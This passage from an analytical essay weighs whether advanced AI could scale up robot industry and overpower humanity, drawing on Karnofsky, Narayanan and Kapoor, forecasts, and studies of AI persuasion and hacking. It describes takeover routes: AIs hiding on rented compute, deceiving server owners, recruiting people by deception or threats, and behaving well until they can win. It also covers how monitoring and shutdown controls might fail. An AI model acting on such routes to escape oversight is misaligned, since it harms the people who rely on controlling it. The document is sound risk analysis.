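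The wartime example differs a little from Alexander's description, because Willow Run, the Michigan plant that reached a bomber an hour, was a new one that Ford built on farmland. Alexander and Kokotajlo also thought that a million robots a month would be about four times Tesla's output of cars, but Tesla made about 150,000 cars a month in 2024, so it would be nearly seven times. Robots are much lighter than cars, though. If each weighed 60 kilograms, a million of them would weigh less than a quarter as much as the cars Tesla makes in a month, so steel supply would not be a problem.

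The supply of gears might limit how fast robot production could grow. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Making a million a month would be 750 times as many. Each robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoid robots, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

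Denain and Rivière also looked at sudden jumps in demand for complicated goods. American fighter plane production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and synthetic rubber production, which started from almost nothing, grew 4.65-fold. If companies were making 200,000 humanoid robots a year by the end of 2027, reaching a million a month a year later would take 60-fold growth.

Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million robots a year would be plausible three years after such a jump in demand, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Alexander's figure of 12 million a year is similar, but he expects it after only one year. Their estimate doesn't rule his out, because it assumes that ordinary people run everything and that robots don't help build other robots. An American car plant takes 6 to 10 months to switch to a new kind of vehicle, which would leave little of that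 year for making the gears and fixing the production line.

### Patel's ten years

Patel objected that humanoid robots are more complicated than bombers, and Alexander replied that modern factories are more advanced than wartime ones. Kokotajlo then asked when the robot economy could continue indefinitely without people, running its own computers and expanding its own industry. Patel guessed "maybe 2040", but said he would need to think about the numbers. Kokotajlo summarised this as ten years, compared with his own estimate of one, though 2040 is about twelve years from early 2028.

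Patel's main reason was again that new technology depends on unrelated industries. He imagined asking a million superintelligences in the 1960s to cure cancer. If the cure required a detailed computer simulation of a cell, they would first have to go through forty years of progress in making chips. Alexander answered that they would look for a cure that didn't need the chips. That is a good reply about cancer, but AIs that want to survive without people would still need chips, because they run on them. They would have to take over one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, or build a simpler one.

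Kokotajlo agreed with Patel about how the process would work but disagreed, mainly about its speed. He said the important part of the scenario ends when the robots no longer need people, so it would not matter much if nanotechnology took another hundred years.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their forecasts in both directions since publishing the scenario. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected superintelligence in 2034. They objected to such coverage and said they had never been confident about 2027, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, shortened the forecasts slightly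 again and estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

Those updates forecast what AI will be able to do, not how quickly factories would multiply afterwards. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that it is hard to predict how long robots would take to double in number. In the scenario, most of the industrial growth happens in 2028 and 2029.

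### How long industry takes to double

If robots could do all the work of making more robots, industry could grow as fast as it could copy itself. AI 2027 estimates that Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs well under a million tons and produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year. A factory can therefore produce its own weight in goods in well under a year. But Tesla assembles parts from many other factories, which depend on mines, smelters and power stations, and all of these would have to grow too.

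*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates how quickly factories as a whole could reproduce themselves. Each year American manufacturers add value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. Forethought cuts this estimate to roughly one year because robots could work at night and AI could manage the factories better. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

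Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubles after every three, and the first three take three years, the next three would take 18 months and the three after that nine months. There would then be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years. This result depends heavily on how quickly robot costs fall, and Forethought found no trustworthy data on that.

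Forethought also expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. Forethought multiplies the gains from better workers, better-run companies and people moving into manual jobs to get about ten times today's physical output. This seems too high without a lot of new equipment, because even a worker following perfect instructions can't make a furnace melt steel twice as fast.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, takes equipment into account. The calculation, in the longer series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses American government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and finds the fastest rate at which all of them could expand together if robots and computers did all the work. For a growth rate *g*, output doubles every

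ln 2 / *g*

years. These are the results with factories running day and night:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | *g* per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Industry has to make the robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to finish | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

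All these figures describe an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. In the United States today, machinery is 1.1% of output, compared with about 17% in the fastest-growing economy Binder found. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates how long the shift to such an economy would take, using energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size. If people invested half of all output and new capacity took half a year to become useful, energy production would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3.

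In the model, money also takes time to turn into factories. Investing more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because there are not yet enough machines to make the additional machines. A buyer can acquire a car company quickly, but this only transfers its existing equipment to a new owner.

Binder assumes no new technology beyond AI and robots that can do every job, so a superintelligence that invented better methods might build faster than the model predicts. But the model also understates some difficulties. It groups machinery into a few broad industries, so it doesn't capture how a shortage of one kind of gear might hold up everything else. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of nine objections to very fast growth, similarly concludes that such growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because of physical bottlenecks in production.

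A robot economy could also become self-sufficient before the whole economy doubled. It would need a working version of every necessary industry, but each could be small. So Kokotajlo can expect self-sufficiency within a year or so even if Binder is right about energy. The growth estimates don't show how long it would take to automate the last few industries that still depended on skilled people, and Patel's doubts are mostly about that.

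### A shortage that money has not fixed

By December 2026, AI companies had plenty of money and demand but still could not get memory chips without taking them from other buyers. The market research company IDC said that supply agreements and AI orders had taken about half of available memory capacity. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), IDC expected phone and computer shipments to each fall about 14% in 2026 and fall again in 2027. IDC expected companies to sell about 180 million phones for under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

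Three companies make most of the world's memory chips. They lost billions of dollars when prices collapsed in 2023, which made them cautious about building new factories. A new factory usually takes at least two years to build and start up. The kind of memory AI uses also limits supply. Micron, one of the three companies, has said that making it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory.

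The factories depend on equipment that is also hard to make. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. A customer who offered twice the price might get its machines sooner, but the offer would not double the number ASML had to sell that year.

This is evidence against the idea that an AI with a large budget could quickly expand the industry it runs on. But a rich buyer can get a lot without expanding production, as AI companies did when they secured a large share of the world's memory chips by outbidding phone and computer makers.

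### What better planning could save

Some construction delays have little to do with physics. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a car or robot factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Concrete sets equally fast in both places, so much of the difference must come from permits, contracts and how the work is organised. Forecasting could also save time. If memory companies had known in 2023 how much memory AI would need, they could have had new factories running by 2026.

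A factory also takes time to reach full production after it opens. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first cars within a year of breaking ground in 2019, but did not make 700,000 in a year until 2022. Ford's Willow Run plant made only 56 bombers in 1942 and reached one an hour in 1944. Ford had trouble housing workers there, and the military kept changing the bomber's design. A good planner might have prevented both problems.

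Alexander thinks a superintelligence would be especially useful at this stage. He says SpaceX moved fast partly because Elon Musk pressed workers to speed up one part after another, and that the main limit was Musk's time. If a rocket's supply chain has 10,000 parts, an AI could give each its own full-time manager. Patel replies that SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments, many of which failed in unexpected ways. More managers would shorten the time between experiments, and better ones might avoid some of the failures.

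Even a superintelligence might have to wait months to improve how chips are made. A wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, typically takes about three months to go through hundreds of steps, and engineers often can't tell whether a change worked until the end. Ten rounds of changes, each depending on the last, would take two and a half years. Wafers spend part of the three months queueing for machines, so factories already let urgent test wafers go first. If that cut each round to one month, ten rounds would take ten months, and an AI that needed only four rounds would finish in four months.

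Some of the other delays come from safety inspections, environmental rules and planning laws. In AI 2027, as Lifland described it to AXRP, the American and Chinese governments set up special zones where the robot economy can operate without restrictions, because each fears falling behind the other. Without those zones, the scenario's factories would take longer to build, even with an equally clever AI running them.

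## Would it need new technology to overpower people?

An AI that had to wait years for new factories could still use the ones that exist. Holden Karnofsky thinks that might be enough. In his 2022 essay on Cold Takes, AI systems about as capable as skilled people defeat humanity through their numbers and resources. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He expects them to develop weapons along the way, but nothing beyond what a very large number of skilled people could produce. If he is right, people could lose control of AI even if the sceptics are right about nanotechnology and robot factories. He leaves aside why AI systems would want to do this. (Karnofsky used to help run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.)

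### Counting the copies

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just finished training one can use the same computers to run a great many copies. If training took *C* arithmetic operations and each copy needs *r* operations a second, the number of copies that could run for a time *t* is

*C* / (*rt*)

Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes *C* is 10³⁰ and *r* is 10¹⁴ for an AI that arrives around 2036. Dividing *C* by *r* gives 10¹⁶ seconds, enough to run about 317 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times as many as the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies would not need to sleep, so they could work as many hours as 1.3 billion people with 40-hour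 weeks.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Operations used in training | Copies, at 10¹⁴ operations a second each | Copies, at 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 317 million | 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 3,200 |

The largest models of 2025 took a few times 10²⁶ operations to train. If human-level AI came from a model of that size, its developer could run about as many copies on the training computers as a large company has employees, far too few to rival humanity. Big developers own more chips than a single training run uses, and Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and rent more chips, but the number of copies would still be limited by how many chips exist. Running 317 million copies would take about 32 million of Nvidia's H100s, which would draw 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors.

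### Could people just switch them off?

Karnofsky accepts that people could make a takeover harder by shutting down the servers, so the AIs would need computers that nobody could switch off. He suggests that they could recruit people to rent or buy property for them, using deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. They might also make a company believe that its servers were doing useful work when they were doing something else. Most of the AIs would behave well until they had a good chance of winning, much as people in an unhappy country may seem peaceful until a revolution starts.

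Keeping the number of AIs small might not help. With few other AIs competing for the computing power available to rent, a single AI that got loose could rent a lot of it and multiply quickly.

The power required makes it doubtful that a huge population of AIs could hide in a fairly small space, perhaps underground, as Karnofsky thinks. By his figures, 10,000 copies would need only about 1,000 H100s and 0.7 megawatts, which a small company could rent without attracting attention. A million copies would need 70 megawatts and a large building that gives off a lot of heat. Hundreds of millions could only run openly, on computers whose owners trusted them. So the AIs that could outnumber people would mostly be ones that people had chosen to run.

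Another common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't protect people if the AIs cooperate against them. Copies of one model might well cooperate, since they would presumably have the same goals. He gives less reason to expect cooperation between models from rival companies.

Coups are some evidence that a small group can take control without new technology. About half of the roughly 450 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. But the plotters were usually officers who already commanded soldiers, and each group was trying to take over only one country.

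### Power without intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can stop capable AI systems from becoming powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that technology gives humans this power. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate.

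Narayanan and Kapoor divide the usual worry into two steps: more capable AI systems gain more power, and then people lose control of them. They would concentrate on preventing the first step, whereas those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent it and so concentrate on giving AI good goals. To limit an AI's power, a company can give it access only to the files and accounts it needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test an AI on unimportant decisions before trusting it with important ones.

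In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales takes power to be roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, a definition that fits this approach even better. Money is an example. It is useful only while other people accept it, and a bank can freeze an account.

In February 2016, hackers who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank sent instructions to move nearly $1 billion out of its account in New York. Banks blocked or reversed most of the transfers, but the thieves still got away with $81 million. At $2 an hour for an H100, a typical price in 2025, that money would rent about 4,600 for a year, enough to run 46,000 of Karnofsky's copies. Such controls might therefore stop most of a theft and still let an AI steal enough to get started.

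Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that people will have AI too. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Chess is an exception, because a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than play its moves. They think few important tasks are like chess, since most don't depend on very fast calculation.

Alexander and his colleagues disagree in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They accept that intelligence is hard to measure on one scale, but point out that Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew. They also see no reason to think that people with good tools are close to the limit of what is possible. They think Narayanan and Kapoor's controls suit an early stage, when AI is near the human level. They compare securing computers against a much more capable opponent to guarding against espionage.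 The CIA has good security but still has to worry about whether its staff are working for Russia.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that human ability was never fixed by biology, so better AI often makes people more capable too. They added that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

This answer works only if the tools reliably serve the people using them. If a security team checks an AI's work with copies of the same AI, the copies could share any fault in its goals. A team with several independent tools, some much simpler than the system they monitor, would be better protected. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something like this, but it gets harder as the gap in ability grows.

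The two sides also disagree about how carefully people will hand over control. Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often with little say from their institutions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures show that people quickly adopt AI as an adviser, which is very different from letting it sign prescriptions or run a department. Military use matters more here, because an AI that already controlled weapons would not have to invent any. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission if their essay is used to answer Karnofsky.

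### Which powers?

The writer David Chapman makes a more basic objection, that people who worry about superintelligence assume it would have superpowers but rarely examine which ones or how it would get them. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and then became much more powerful through culture, without becoming cleverer. Nobody really knows how much intelligence contributes to science and technology.

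Chapman exaggerates how recently humans became powerful. By 12,000 years ago, before most people farmed, humans had spread to every continent except Antarctica and had probably helped to wipe out many large animals. The exaggeration doesn't affect his main point, though. Bostrom did list particular powers a superintelligence might have, such as hacking and manipulating people, and Karnofsky repeats the list. But someone still has to show that greater intelligence would make these powers possible.

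Karnofsky's argument largely avoids the problem, because it relies on things that people of ordinary ability already do. Criminals break into computers, traders make fortunes and recruiters for bad causes find followers. Chapman's view that power comes from accumulated tools also helps Karnofsky's argument, since his AIs would have access to many of those tools. He needs to show that the AIs could do such things on a large enough scale while people tried to stop them. There is now some evidence about persuasion and hacking.

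### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, then rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved it.

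| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

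The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that people are already close to the limit at persuasion and that speed matters in few tasks.

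But Narayanan and Kapoor's actual prediction was narrower, and nobody has properly tested it. They said that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Changing an opinion about policy requires no sacrifice. In a final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that people often give to charity willingly.

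People can also avoid a conversation they don't want. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The first effect may be small partly because people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy.

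The two studies are compatible, because AI is very persuasive when someone sets out to discuss a subject with it, and much less so when it has to wait for a chance to raise it. The effect also partly fades. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments about half of it remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on a large scale outside experiments, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

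This evidence is more reassuring about elections than about takeover. An AI trying to escape control might need to persuade only one system administrator who already talks to it all day, and it would not need to sway millions of voters. No experiment has measured what an AI could get such a person to do. Human swindlers do get people to act against their own interests, and Americans reported losing more than $1 billion to romance scams in 2023.

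Recruiting strangers on a large scale would be risky, however. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help an AI. If it approached 10 million people, it would gain 1,000 helpers. But if only one in 1,000 of the others reported the approach, the authorities would receive about 10,000 reports.

### Computer security

An AI that could break into computers could get money, secrets and more places to run without persuading anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The organisations were meant to use it to secure their software.

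Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws first and fix them. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. Anthropic decided to give its model to defenders first for the same reason.

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until people install the fix. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Finding a flaw before attackers do may be enough to protect a web browser that updates itself overnight, but not a hospital scanner or factory controller that nobody has updated in years.

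Getting into many computers is also easier than keeping control of them, because owners who notice can disconnect the machines and restore their data from backups. Some of the most dangerous systems also have people in the chain of command. Launching an American land-based nuclear missile, for instance, requires officers to turn keys. An AI trying to take over the computers that target nuclear weapons, as Alexander imagined, would have to deceive or bypass those people.

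### Among tigers, or inside a city

A person dropped among tigers has no rifle because they are cut off from civilisation. Developers build an AI inside civilisation, so the objection about the missing rifle largely doesn't apply to it.

But an AI can be inside a civilisation without controlling it. Nearly everything it could use, including the computers it runs on, belongs to somebody who can defend it. Tigers have no idea where rifles come from and can't cut off the supply of ammunition, but people know which buildings contain the chips and where the power lines run, so they could try to shut the AI down.

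People's advantage depends on whether they are willing to use it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Switching off AI systems that did much of the work in hospitals, banks and power companies could do far more damage, and officials would hesitate if they were unsure that anything was wrong. Switching them off would be much easier while people could still do the work themselves.

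Unlike tigers, people can also side with an outsider against their own kind. When Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of whom hated Aztec rule. Smallpox, steel and horses also helped him, so alliances only partly explain his victory. Still, a newcomer with something to offer can exploit existing divisions, and an AI would find many of them.

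An AI without a robot economy would depend on people to run its power stations and make its chips, whereas hunters don't depend on the tigers they kill. It might be able to rule people, but it could not get rid of them, and workers could strike or sabotage the equipment. That leverage would not necessarily save them, because some people might cooperate. Germany governed occupied France largely through French officials and police, and an AI with similar help could put people to work building the robots that would replace them.
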